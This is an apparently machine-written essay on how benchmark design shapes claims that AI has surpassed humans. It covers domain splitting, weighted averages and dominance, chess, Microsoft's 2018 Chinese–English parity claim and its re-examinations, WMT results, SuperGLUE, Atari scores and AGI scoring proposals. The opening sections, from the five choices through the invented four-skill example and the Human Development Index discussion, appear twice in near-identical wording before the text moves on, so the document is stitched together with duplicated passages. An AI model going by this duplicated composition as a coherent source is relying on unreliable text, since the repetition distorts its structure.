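# How the division of tasks shapes claims that AI has surpassed humans

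## What a claim that AI has surpassed humans contains

To claim that artificial intelligence (AI) has surpassed humans is to say that an AI system does better than people at some set of tasks. Researchers have compared AI with people since the early days of the field, first at games such as chess and later on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with an agreed scoring method. Employers, governments and the public use the results to judge which work AI can take over and what risks it brings.

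Comparisons between AI and humans often give conflicting results. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) collects several examples. On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, specialists averaged about 70% while leading models scored 85 to 88%. Yet in tests of AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, the best systems reached only 50 to 70% of human performance. Newer models have since replaced these, but the reason for the conflict still applies. Romero and colleagues attribute it partly to the choice of tasks and people. On closer inspection, a comparison involves five choices.

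### The five choices

Anyone who compares AI with humans has to choose a unit of comparison, which may be a sentence, a document, a task, a project or a whole occupation. A system can do better than humans on a small unit and worse on a larger one that contains it. The essay *Superhuman?*, written when GPT-4 was OpenAI's leading model, gives a medical example in which GPT-4 could make good diagnoses but could also get simple arithmetic wrong when writing the prescription, an error that a test of diagnoses alone would miss.

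The tester then sorts tasks into domains, which are groups reported under one name, such as mathematics or persuasion. The boundaries are a matter of judgement. For example, recall of history and recall of biology could be one domain or two.

The claim also contains a rule for combining several scores into one composite score. Most testers take an average, which is compensatory, meaning that strength in one domain can make up for weakness in another. Multiplying the scores penalises weakness much more heavily, and a family of formulas called generalised means lets the tester choose how heavy the penalty is.

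The human baseline is the performance the AI must beat, measured in particular people under stated conditions. The budget is the time, money or computation that each side may use on an attempt. People usually do better with ten hours than with ten minutes, and so do many AI systems, but their scores may rise at different rates as the budget grows.

### An invented example

Suppose a job draws on four skills, and a tester scores an AI system and a person from 0 to 100 on each.

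| Skill | AI | Human | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall of facts | 95 | 60 | +35 |
| Arithmetic | 99 | 70 | +29 |
| Noticing missing information | 40 | 80 | −40 |
| Dealing with a client | 30 | 85 | −55 |
| Mean | 66.0 | 73.8 | −7.8 |

The human has the higher mean score. Suppose the tester then splits recall into three domains, say tax law, company law and accounting, and both sides score the same in each as they did on recall. With six domains instead of four, the AI averages 75.7 and the human 69.2. Splitting recall into just two domains would also put the AI ahead, by 71.8 to 71.0.

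Merging skills can also change the result. If the tester combines the last two skills into one domain called "judgement", the human's two strong results count once instead of twice, and the AI leads by 76.3 to 70.8. If the tester instead splits client work into three parts, the human leads by 77.5 to 54.0.

Changing the rule for combining the scores matters just as much. If the scores are independent chances of success, and the job fails when any of the four skills fails, the human finishes it with probability 0.60 × 0.70 × 0.80 × 0.85, or 29%, and the AI with probability 0.95 × 0.99 × 0.40 × 0.30, or 11%. The AI's near-perfect arithmetic hardly helps, because even with perfect recall and arithmetic it would finish only 12% of the time.

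The product also depends on how the skills are listed. If the job needs all three recall subjects, and each can fail separately, the human finishes 10.3% of the time and the AI 10.2%. Under the average, the same split changed only how the skills were counted, but here it is a checkable claim that the job can go wrong in three separate ways. That claim may well be false, since a person who knows tax law probably knows some company law, so the failures would tend to occur together.

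### Why a list of domains is a set of weights

A weighted average multiplies each score by a positive weight, and the weights add up to one. A plain average also has weights, which are set by the list of domains. With four skills, each has a weight of 25%. Splitting recall into three gave each of six domains a sixth, which raised recall's total weight to 50% and cut every other skill's to about 17%. By splitting each domain into the right number of equal parts, a tester can produce weights in any whole-number ratio without mentioning weights.

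If the AI leads on at least one domain and the human on at least one other, some set of positive weights puts the AI ahead on the composite and another puts the human ahead. The AI's lead on the composite is the sum of its leads on the separate domains, each multiplied by its weight. As more of the weight moves to a domain where the AI leads, its losses on the other domains shrink towards zero while its gain on that domain does not, so the total eventually turns positive. The same argument works for the human. In the invented example the weights need not be extreme, since the two sides draw level when recall carries about 39% of the weight and the other skills share the rest equally.

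The exception is dominance, where one side is at least as good on every component and better on at least one. Every term in the sum is then zero or positive, so no choice of weights can reverse the verdict. Foster, McGillivray and Seth (2012), in *Rank Robustness of Composite Indices*, prove that a ranking by weighted average holds under every possible set of weights if and only if the higher-ranked side is at least as good on every component. Their method also covers the geometric mean, because taking logarithms turns a product into a sum. Dominance also does not require the scores to share a unit. A point of recall and a point of client work are hardly the same quantity, but rescaling either score does not change which side is ahead on it.

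Foster and his co-authors developed this for economics and tried it on the Human Development Index, which in its traditional form averaged health, education and standard of living for each country. Among the top ten countries in the 2004 data, only 4 of the 45 pairwise rankings held under all weights. The size of a lead was a poor guide to whether it would survive a change of weights. Australia led Sweden and Ireland led Canada by the same 0.006, but Australia was ahead on all three dimensions, while Ireland trailed on health and would have fallen behind Canada with a modest change of weights.

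They also measure how small a change in the weights would flip the ranking. Let A be the lead under the original weights, and B the largest lead the other side could get under any weights. Then A/(A + B) is the share of the total weight that a critic could move anywhere before the ranking flips. For Ireland over Canada it is 14%. For the human in the invented example, A is 7.75 and B is 35 (with all the weight on recall), which gives 18%.

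Rankings were much more stable across all 177 countries, with 69.7% holding under every set of weights. When two countries are far apart on the index, one often scores higher on everything it measures. I would not expect comparisons between AI and people to be as stable, since AI systems tend to be far ahead on some skills and far behind on others.

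## What a claim that AI has surpassed humans contains

A claim that artificial intelligence (AI) has surpassed humans means that an AI system does better than people at some set of tasks. Researchers have compared the two since the early days of the field, first at games such as chess and later on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with an agreed way of scoring answers. Employers, governments and the public use the results to judge which work AI can take over and what risks it brings.

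Comparisons between AI and humans often give conflicting results. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) collects several examples. On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, specialists averaged about 70% while leading models scored 85 to 88%. Yet in tests of AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, the best systems reached only 50 to 70% of human performance. Romero and colleagues attribute the conflict partly to the choice of tasks and the choice of people. That explanation still applies, although newer models have since replaced the ones tested. A comparison involves five choices.

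### The five choices

Comparing AI with humans requires deciding what counts as one unit of work, which may be a sentence, a document, a task, a project or a whole occupation. A system can outperform humans on a small unit but do worse than them on a larger one that contains it. According to the essay *Superhuman?*, written when GPT-4 was OpenAI's leading model, GPT-4 could give good diagnoses, but when it also had to write the prescription it could make simple arithmetic errors, which a test of diagnoses alone would miss.

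The tester then sorts tasks into named groups, or domains, such as mathematics or persuasion. The boundaries are a matter of judgement. For example, recall of history and recall of biology could form one domain or two.

The next component is a rule for combining several scores into one number, the composite score. Most testers take an average, which is compensatory, meaning that strength in one domain can make up for weakness in another. Multiplying the scores penalises weakness much more heavily, and a family of formulas called generalised means lets the tester choose how heavily to penalise it.

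The human baseline is the performance the AI has to beat, measured from particular people under stated conditions. The last part of the claim is the budget, which is the time, money or computation each side may use on an attempt. People usually do better with ten hours than with ten minutes, and so do many AI systems, but their scores need not rise at the same rate.

### An invented example

Suppose a job draws on four skills, and a tester scores an AI system and a person from 0 to 100 on each.

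| Skill | AI | Human | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall of facts | 95 | 60 | +35 |
| Arithmetic | 99 | 70 | +29 |
| Noticing missing information | 40 | 80 | −40 |
| Dealing with a client | 30 | 85 | −55 |
| Mean | 66.0 | 73.8 | −7.8 |

The human has the higher mean across the four domains. If the tester then splits recall into three subjects, say tax law, company law and accounting, and reports each as its own domain, the ranking can change. Assume that the AI and the human each score the same in every new subject as they did on recall. With six domains instead of four, the AI averages 75.7 and the human 69.2, although neither has changed in ability. Splitting recall into two subjects would have been enough to put the AI ahead, by 71.8 to 71.0.

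Merging skills can also change the scores. If the tester combines the last two skills into a single domain called "judgement", the human's two strong results count once instead of twice, and the AI leads by 76.3 to 70.8. If the tester instead splits client work into three parts, the human leads by 77.5 to 54.0.

Changing the rule for combining the scores matters just as much. If the scores are independent chances of success, and the job fails when any of the four skills fails, the human finishes it with probability 0.60 × 0.70 × 0.80 × 0.85, or 29%. The AI finishes it with probability 0.95 × 0.99 × 0.40 × 0.30, or 11%. The AI's near-perfect arithmetic hardly helps, since even perfect recall and arithmetic would raise its chance of finishing to only 12%.

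The product also depends on how the skills are listed. If the job needs all three recall subjects, and each can fail separately, the human finishes 10.3% of the time and the AI 10.2%. Under the average, splitting recall into three subjects changed only how the skills were counted. Under the product, the split is a factual claim that the job has three separate ways to go wrong, and someone could check it. The claim may well be false. A person who knows tax law probably knows some company law, so the failures would tend to occur together.

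### Why a list of domains is a set of weights

A weighted average multiplies each score by a positive weight and adds the results, with the weights summing to one. A plain average gives every domain the same weight, so the list of domains determines how much each skill counts. With four skills as the domains, each counts for 25%. Splitting recall into three made six domains, each with a weight of one sixth, which raised recall's total to 50% and cut every other skill to about 17%. A tester can produce weights in any whole-number ratio, without mentioning weights, by splitting each domain into the right number of equal parts.

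If the AI leads on at least one domain and the human on at least one other, some set of positive weights puts the AI ahead on the composite and another puts the human ahead. The AI's lead on the composite is the sum of its leads on the separate domains, each multiplied by its weight. When nearly all the weight is on a domain where the AI leads, its losses elsewhere count for too little to cancel that lead. The same argument works for the human. The weights need not be extreme, since in the invented example the two sides tie when recall carries about 39% of the weight and the other skills share the rest equally.

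The exception is dominance, where one side is at least as good on every component and better on at least one. Every term in the sum is then zero or positive, so no choice of weights can reverse the verdict. Foster, McGillivray and Seth (2012) prove in *Rank Robustness of Composite Indices* that a ranking by weighted average holds under every possible set of weights if and only if the higher-ranked side is at least as good on every component. Their method also covers the geometric mean, because taking logarithms turns a product into a sum. Dominance also does not require the scores to share a unit. A point of recall and a point of client work are hardly the same quantity, but stretching or squeezing either scale does not change which side scores higher on it.

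Foster and colleagues tested whether country rankings on the Human Development Index hold when the weights change. In its traditional form, the index averaged health, education and standard of living for each country. Among the top ten countries in the 2004 data, only 4 of the 45 pairwise rankings held under all weights. The size of a lead was a poor guide to whether it would hold. Australia led Sweden by 0.006 and was ahead on all three dimensions, so no change of weights could reverse their order. Ireland led Canada by the same 0.006 but trailed on health, and a modest change of weights would have reversed the order.

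They also measure how modest a change in the weights could flip the ranking. Let A be the lead under the original weights, and B the largest lead that the other side could get under any weights. Then A/(A + B) is the share of the total weight that a critic could move anywhere before the ranking flips. For Ireland over Canada, it is 14%. For the human in the invented example, A is 7.75 and B is 35 (reached by putting all the weight on recall), which gives 18%.

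Across all 177 countries, 69.7% of the rankings held under every set of weights. When two countries are far apart on the index, the higher-ranked one often scores higher on every component. Comparisons between AI and people are unlikely to hold as often, since AI systems tend to be far ahead on some skills and behind on others.

Setting the weights by hand does not remove the problem, because the weights people choose also depend on how the list is divided. Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988), in *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, asked people to weight the considerations in decisions with three objectives, and varied how finely the list spelled out the objectives. People gave significantly more weight to the parts with more detail. *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases* bases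 a correction on the conjecture that this happens because people start by dividing the weight equally at each branching of the list, then adjust too little towards what they actually care about.

Berriaud and Wattenhofer (2025) propose a more mechanical remedy in *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces*. They point out that adding near-copies of a task to a benchmark favours the models that were good at the original. In their scheme, the designer assigns a distance to each pair of tasks, with similar tasks closer together, and a formula makes close neighbours share their weight. This would block the trick with the recall subjects. But the practitioner has to choose the distances, and a tester who sets a large distance between tax law and company law gets most of the extra weight back.

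### Chess, and the limits of dominance

Chess is the clear case of dominance, although it took a while to become one. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ to 2½. The following year a program called Rebel 10 beat Viswanathan Anand, then second in the world, by 5 to 3. Rebel won the four fastest games 3–1 and two fifteen-minute games 1½–½, while Anand won the two games at tournament pace 1½–½. The total therefore depended on the mix of time limits. At the same scoring rates, a match with four slow games and two at each of the faster speeds would have ended 4–4.

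Chess programs now come out ahead of humans at every time limit and with either colour, so changing the mix of games no longer helps the human. The last known human win against a top program under normal tournament conditions dates from November 2005. By 2009 a program on a mobile phone was playing at grandmaster level while searching fewer than 20,000 positions a second, against Deep Blue's 200 million, so programs no longer needed Deep Blue's search speed to play at that level. To have a practical chance, a strong grandmaster needs the program to start without one of its knights. David Smerdon, an Australian grandmaster, beat the program Komodo 5–1 on those terms in 2020.

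Few activities have a fixed unit, a fixed way of scoring and a clock, as chess does. In other activities, dominance does not depend on the choice of weights, but it still depends on the list of components. Suppose that, in the invented example, we average recall with noticing missing information, and arithmetic with client work. The human now leads by 70 to 67.5 on one domain and by 77.5 to 64.5 on the other. The human therefore appears to dominate, because the averages hide the AI's two large advantages.

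The same caution applies to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind proposal for tracking progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI with the full range of human abilities. It divides cognition into ten faculties, such as memory, reasoning and attention, and plots where a system ranks among people on each one. A system might score above the human median on all ten or, on a more demanding test, reach the 99th percentile on all ten. Under either test, strength in one faculty can't make up for weakness in another. But each faculty's score combines many tasks, so someone still has to decide how much weight each task gets.

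### Strength and effort

Except in cases like chess, someone who calls a system "superhuman" without elaborating leaves out how strong the system is and how much effort it takes.

The strength of the claim can be better than the average person, better than the average expert, better than all but the very best, or better than everyone. These levels can be far apart. CheXNet, a 2017 model for spotting pneumonia on chest X-rays, outperformed three of the four radiologists in its test. Since fewer than one person in a hundred is a radiologist, it was better than 99% of humanity but worse than one of the four specialists. GPT-4's results on the American bar exam show a similar gap. *Superhuman?* recounts that OpenAI put the model at the 90th percentile of test takers, and that a later re-examination put it at the 69th percentile overall and the 48th among people who passed.

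Proposals differ on which people should form the baseline. Burnell and colleagues propose a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, given the same instructions and tools as the AI. Romero and colleagues would use the whole world population. They rate a question by the share of humanity that could answer it, on a logarithmic scale. With a base of ten, a tenth as many people succeed at each level up. Nobody has tested the whole world, so they ask a language model to extrapolate from the groups that have taken the tests, which makes the baseline partly an AI's estimate of how people would perform.

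At a minimum, a reader needs to know what the human baseline was. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI models in chemistry and biology, developers state how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited, how long they had, and any important difference between their test and the AI's. These details can change what a result means. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which tests whether language models can build AI agents, had two people attempt each task with a soft limit of four hours and let them use an AI coding assistant. Its baseline is therefore people with AI, which is much harder to beat than people alone. The AI system trailed the stronger of the two people on most tasks, though neither side was consistently ahead. With two people per task, the result also depends heavily on whether the AI is compared with the better of them or with both.

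Effort has levels as well. A system may do a task for a negligible sum, about what a person would charge, far more, or an astronomical amount. A system that beats everyone alive at 10,000 dollars a task and one that beats the average person for pennies are both impressive, but a business would use them very differently. Time has levels too. Burnell and colleagues note that a system that fixes a bug in one minute is much more useful than one that takes six hours. They want testers to measure speed alongside the ten faculties because speed depends partly on hardware and networks.

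### Whether human level is the right threshold

So far human performance has been the benchmark, and some researchers think it is the wrong one. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) argues that people are specialists, good at what evolution demanded of them and poor at much else. Magnus Carlsen is widely considered the greatest chess player in history, but he is bad at chess compared with ordinary software. On the paper's view, AI can be powerful without matching people at everything, and a better measure is how quickly a system learns useful new tasks.

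Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has objected that human brains are extremely general, meaning they could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real people have limited time, memory and attention, which is in effect a point about budgets. Their own proposal still requires the five choices, since they leave open how to decide which tasks are useful, and any answer is another set of weights.

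People mostly want to know whether AI can do some particular thing, such as speed up research, displace workers or carry out a cyberattack. A system may manage this while remaining below humans on some component of the task, because one skill can substitute for another. The first chess programs to beat grandmasters, for example, probably had worse intuition about positions and made up for it by calculating. Low cost can also compensate for lower quality. An AI's failure at some skill is therefore reassuring about a danger only if the danger requires that skill. By the time a system matches people on its worst skill, it may be far ahead of them on the rest, so AI could reach human level on everything long after it has the effects that this threshold was supposed to warn of.

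An AI's strengths sometimes can't make up for its weaknesses. In the job that needs all four skills, they barely helped, and a research project with one step that only people can do will go no faster than that step allows. The disagreement is over which outcomes let strengths make up for weaknesses. *Superhuman?* adds that the standard of beating humans at every task is misleading because it both hides the areas where AI is already ahead and makes people look easier to replace than they are. For any specific use, Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the system on the actual work from beginning to end, whatever its profile of abilities.

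## Machine translation: judged by the sentence and by the document

In March 2018, Microsoft researchers announced that their system translated Chinese news into English as well as professional translators did. By August, two other groups had asked people to judge the same translations in a different way and found the human versions better.

### Microsoft's claim

*Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (Hassan, Aue and colleagues, 2018) used a test set of 2,001 sentences from news articles. The set came from the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), which runs a yearly competition between translation systems. Bilingual crowd workers, who do short paid tasks online, rated the translations. They saw one Chinese sentence and one English translation at a time, and moved a slider from 0 to 100 to show how accurately the English conveyed the meaning. The sentences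 came in random order, so nobody read an article from start to finish.

The team defined "human parity" as no statistically significant difference between the scores of the machine and human translations. The best system met this definition, averaging 69.0 against 68.5 for the human translation. This is weaker than showing that the two are equal, because a test with few or noisy ratings will often miss a real difference. But Microsoft's main result rested on at least 1,827 ratings for each set of translations, and the team repeated the test on other samples of sentences and planted damaged translations to catch careless raters. Hassan and colleagues also said that parity did not mean the system beat people or made no errors, and that the result might not carry over to other languages or kinds of text.

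Microsoft chose the strictest of the test's three human baselines. The 68.5 belonged to translators who worked from scratch. A version that people made by correcting Google Translate's output scored 67.3, and the English text that WMT published scored 62.1. The system was significantly better than both, so with either as the baseline, Microsoft could have announced that its system had surpassed humans.

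### The same translations, judged again

*Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?* (Läubli, Sennrich and Volk, 2018) compared the output of Microsoft's best system with the from-scratch human translation. Professional translators with an average of 13.7 years of experience saw the two versions side by side and picked the better one or declared a tie, sometimes for a single sentence and sometimes for a whole article of about eight sentences. Four of them saw the Chinese and judged which version conveyed its meaning better, while another four saw only the English and judged which read better.

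| Question | Unit | Machine better | Tie | Human better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning | Sentence | 50% | 9% | 41% |
| Meaning | Document | 37% | 11% | 52% |
| Fluency | Sentence | 32% | 17% | 51% |
| Fluency | Document | 22% | 29% | 50% |

The translators preferred the machine version when judging the meaning of single sentences, but not significantly. This was consistent with Microsoft's result, even though the raters were experts and the scoring method was different. When the same translators judged the meaning of whole documents, they significantly preferred the human version. They preferred the human version for fluency in both conditions, and chose the machine version even less often when they could read the whole article. Microsoft had asked its raters only about meaning, so it had not tested fluency separately.

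The human translations' lead on meaning is less certain than it looks, because four translators judged the same 50 documents and their verdicts are not independent. If each document counts once, by majority vote, the human version is preferred for 25 documents and the machine version for 16, with 9 ties. A gap of that size could easily arise by chance. On fluency the same count is 33 to 12, which is very unlikely to be chance.

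Toral, Castilho and colleagues (2018), in *Attaining the Unattainable?*, looked at where the test sentences came from. Half were originally written in English. The WMT organisers had translated these into Chinese, and Microsoft's system was translating them back. Translated text tends to be simpler than original text, and by one measure the vocabulary of the Chinese originals was 13% more varied than that of the translations.

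Toral and colleagues asked five people to rank the human translation, Microsoft's and Google Translate's, with the sentences in order and the neighbouring ones in view. They converted the rankings into scores, with higher scores being better. For articles originally written in Chinese, the human version scored 1.94 and Microsoft's 1.20, a significant difference. For those originally written in English, Microsoft's scored 1.06 and the human version 0.77, which was not a significant difference. They also reanalysed Microsoft's own ratings and found a similar pattern. The human version led by about 5 points out of 100 on the Chinese originals. That lead was just short of significant in an analysis of all the ratings (p = 0.06) but was significant in an analysis of the Chinese originals alone. Microsoft's data had contained some evidence of a human lead, which disappeared when Microsoft's team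 averaged the results for the Chinese and English originals.

The raters' expertise also affected the results. On the Chinese originals, the two professional translators put the human version ahead by 2.25 to 1.20. The three raters without translation training, all researchers in language technology, put it ahead by only 1.32 to 0.94. That difference was not significant, so their ratings would still have met Microsoft's definition of parity. The professionals also agreed with each other more often than the researchers did.

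Finally, the human translations also had faults. One began "Take a look of the astounding architecture", where Microsoft's system had written "A sneak peek at the stunning architecture". Toral and colleagues suspected that an inexperienced translator had done the work, or that someone had lightly corrected a machine's output. Their examples come from the half of the texts originally written in English, where the translators worked from clumsy Chinese, but Toral and colleagues argue that a careful professional would have fixed such errors. If they are right, the human baseline was lower than the phrase "professional human translators" suggests.

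The two studies suggest that no single change was enough to overturn the claim about meaning. Human and machine translations still tied when professionals judged single sentences from Chinese originals, and also when non-experts could see the neighbouring sentences. Human translations came out ahead when professionals could see the context. These results come from a handful of raters and one language direction.

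### What a single sentence hides

Suppose a Chinese article introduces a mayor, Ms Li, and two sentences later reports her resignation without repeating the subject, as Chinese grammar allows. English needs a subject, so a system that translates each sentence separately has to add one without the context that identifies her. It may produce "He resigned on Friday", which is good English and a fair translation of that sentence alone. A rater who sees only that sentence has no reason to mark it down, but anyone reading the article can see that it is wrong.

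Names and technical terms cause the same problem. Läubli and colleagues describe a six-sentence article about an app that the human translator called "WeChat Move the Car" throughout. The machine translation used "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move", so a reader might think the article was about three apps. Linking words such as "however" also depend on the previous sentence, and the human translator chose them better.

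Microsoft's system translated one sentence at a time, while the human translators could read the whole article. The test also showed raters single sentences, so they lacked the context needed to notice errors the system made by translating each sentence without the rest of the article.

Errors that show only across sentences explain the reversal better than small differences between sentences, which could add up over a document and make a human lead easier to see. When raters judged single sentences on meaning, they had leaned towards the machine, so adding up their verdicts should have helped it. However, one serious mistake could also outweigh several good sentences.

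### Leaderboards for language understanding

Similar problems affected claims about reading and reasoning in the following years. SuperGLUE, a set of ten tests of English understanding from 2019, published a human baseline next to the scores of AI systems. By 2023 the best systems scored above that baseline on six of the ten tests. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) examined how the human scores were obtained.

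On most of the tests, people had answered only a small sample of the questions that the systems answered. On one set of yes/no questions, they answered 100, or 3% of the total. On another test, the workers earned 3.60 dollars an hour, which gave them little reason to be careful. Some of the official answers were also wrong. According to one passage, shower gel is a perfectly acceptable substitute for shampoo, yet the answer key gives "true" to the question of whether washing your hair with it is bad. A system can still give the expected answer by picking up accidental patterns in its training examples, while a person who reads the passage carefully is marked wrong. As with Microsoft's claim, the scores were real, but they were weaker evidence about people's ability than the word "superhuman" implied.

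### Where translation stood in 2025

WMT has since moved to larger units. In *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) gave systems whole documents, all in their original language, and chose difficult ones where they had enough material. The documents ranged from a transcript of less than a minute of speech to a chapter of a story. For most language pairs, raters saw several passages of a document together, marked the errors, and scored each passage from 0 to 100. A passage was usually one or more paragraphs totalling around 100 words, so the scored unit was larger than a sentence but often smaller than a document.

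Fifteen language pairs included a human translation. The table gives the thirteen that used the 0–100 scale.

| Language pair | Human | Best machine | Human lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to Icelandic | 87.5 | 77.6 | +9.9 |
| English to Estonian | 83.1 | 78.8 | +4.3 |
| English to Japanese | 89.2 | 85.8 | +3.4 |
| English to Egyptian Arabic | 78.5 | 77.0 | +1.5 |
| English to Maasai | 9.6 | 9.8 | −0.2 |
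| English to Bhojpuri | 92.6 | 94.9 | −2.3 |
| Czech to Ukrainian | 90.1 | 92.9 | −2.8 |
| English to Ukrainian | 87.3 | 90.3 | −3.0 |
| English to Czech | 84.5 | 88.7 | −4.2 |
| English to Serbian | 88.7 | 94.2 | −5.5 |
| English to Chinese | 82.1 | 88.4 | −6.3 |
| Czech to German | 82.8 | 90.7 | −7.9 |
| English to Russian | 70.5 | 83.4 | −12.9 |

For the other two language pairs, raters only marked errors and a formula produced the score. The human translation came first for Japanese to Chinese and tied with two systems for English to Korean. Human translations were in the top group for six of the fifteen pairs, and at least one machine did significantly better than the human in the other nine. A year earlier, Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2024), in *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, had found human translations in the top group for seven of eleven pairs.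 The languages and texts changed between the two years, so the drop is only a rough measure of how fast the machines improved.

Some of these gaps may reflect the particular translators more than people in general. Different agencies translated into different languages, and each human score comes from one translation, while the machine's score is the best of about eighteen. The Russian human translation, which lost by the most, also got the lowest average score of all the human translations when two AI models graded them. Kocmi and colleagues point out that professionals made these translations but did not revise them as thoroughly as a published book or a sworn legal translation. But some conditions favoured the humans. For Czech speech, the translators worked from human-corrected transcripts, while the systems got the recordings with uncorrected automatic transcripts. The machines still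 scored higher in both language pairs with Czech as the source.

The raters also differed between language pairs. Professional translators rated six of the fifteen pairs, joined by linguists for Chinese and Japanese, and the human version reached the top group in five of these six. Selected crowd workers or a university group that included researchers and students rated the other nine pairs, and the human version reached the top group only once, in Egyptian Arabic. This fits what Toral and colleagues found about expertise in 2018. The difference could also come from the languages themselves, since systems have far less text to learn from in Icelandic and Estonian than in Russian or German.

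Evaluations that mark only errors can also miss what a good translator adds. An MT researcher with translation experience re-examined 40 of the Serbian documents, marking especially natural phrasing as well as mistakes. The researcher marked about 4.2% of the words in the human translation as especially natural, against about 3.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the Google model that had come first in the official ranking. Gemini still ranked above the human translation because it made fewer errors. The human translation rose from sixth in the official ranking to third among the nine translations re-examined.

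The main cause of the 2018 gap has become much weaker, since systems can now read a whole document before translating it. In the 2025 test, GPT-4.1 translated 97% of the material as whole documents and Gemini 2.5 Pro 95%. Some other systems translated much less this way and had to do the rest paragraph by paragraph. In nine language pairs, a machine beat the human translation even though the raters could see the context, so the human advantage on documents had gone for those pairs and those translators. It remained in Icelandic, Estonian and Japanese, though ordinary mistakes within sentences may account for much of it there. WMT did not have people rate the same translations one sentence at a time, so its scores can't show how much of any remaining gap comes from context. It also did not include Chinese to English, the direction of Microsoft's claim.

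### Changes in 2026

The 2026 test set again consists of documents, according to *North Small Translate* (2026), a paper on a translation model from the company Cohere. Raters now score several translations of the same text side by side, a method that *Contrastive ESA* (2026) describes.

Whether systems tie can depend on how finely raters judge them. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) compares several ways of scoring the same eight systems. WMT's ratings separated them into only two groups, one of which contained seven tied systems, while a more detailed method separated them into seven. Under Microsoft's definition, many of those ties would have counted as parity. But finer measurement doesn't necessarily favour people. The same paper finds that machines now surpass the human translation on accuracy, although different scoring methods still rank different systems first.

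The human baseline is also changing. WMT (2026) announced that any reference translations for the year's test would be machine output that people had corrected, or output that people or software had selected. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) suggests how much this could matter. FACET, an AI judge, ranked the year's entries, which for some language pairs included a corrected machine translation, a human translation from scratch, or both. The corrected translations ranked 1.3 on average and the from-scratch ones 13.3, in the middle of the field. In Microsoft's 2018 test, human raters had preferred the from-scratch version.

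The paper offers two explanations. The corrected versions may be more polished, or an AI judge may give higher scores to translations that stay close to the structure of the original than to a human translator's freer versions. Only human ratings can distinguish between these explanations. In either case, a baseline of corrected translations measures the performance of people working with AI, as in *AppSci-Bench*, rather than people alone.

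## Scoring general intelligence: how domains and averages change the total

A translation test measures one activity. A test of general intelligence has to combine many, and the rule for combining them can matter as much as the results. Video games gave an early example. In 2015 researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published DQN, a program that learned to play games for the Atari 2600 console from the picture and the score. They tested it on 49 games, and later work settled on a set of 57. Points in one game mean nothing in another, so the researchers converted each result into a human-normalised score:

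(AI's score − score from random play) ÷ (human's score − score from random play) × 100%

A program that presses buttons at random gets 0%, and one that matches the human, a professional games tester, gets 100%.

In a follow-up paper the same year, Hado van Hasselt and colleagues at DeepMind put DQN's mean over the 49 games at 241% and its median at 93.5%. Its worst result was 0%, on Montezuma's Revenge, where the player earns nothing until they cross a room full of hazards. Depending on the figure, DQN was more than twice as good as the tester, slightly worse, or unable to play. A few games pulled the mean up. In Video Pinball, random play earned 16,257 points and the tester 17,298, so the formula divided DQN's lead over random play by 1,041 points and gave DQN a score of 2,539%. Without that game, the mean would have been about 193%.

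The choice of average also affected which AI system looked best. In 2020 DeepMind's Agent57 became the first system to beat the tester on all 57 games, but its mean and median scores were both slightly lower than those of MuZero, an earlier DeepMind system that scored nothing on Montezuma's Revenge.

The tester whose scores served as the human baseline had practised each game for about two hours. In 2019 Marin Toromanoff and colleagues proposed using human world records instead, and argued that earlier claims of superhuman play might not be accurate. Even Agent57 scores below the human world record on more than half of the games.

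### Ten domains and a total

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) proposed a similar score for general intelligence. They define AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. Their test covers ten domains worth 10 points each, and a system with all 100 points counts as AGI. They used the test to score two OpenAI models.

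| Domain | What it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | From recognising letters to clear prose | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | From arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Solving unfamiliar problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and changing information in mind | 2 | 4 |
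| Long-term memory storage | Learning new things and keeping them | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling knowledge quickly and accurately | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Understanding and producing images and video | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, voice, rhythm and music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

Each domain has smaller parts with their own points. For example, GPT-5 got 6 points for auditory processing: all 4 for speech recognition and 2 of the 3 for the quality of its voice. It got none of the 3 points for distinguishing speech sounds, keeping a rhythm and judging music. Hendrycks and colleagues describe the tasks and give examples, but they don't provide a fixed set of questions. Graders are meant to use the best tests available at the time, and different graders may reach different totals.

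Unlike the Atari scores, these are capped at the adult's level, so no choice of weights can put an AI above the adult. GPT-5 has all 10 points in mathematics, and a system that proved famous open conjectures would get the same score. The total measures only how much of the adult's range a system is missing.

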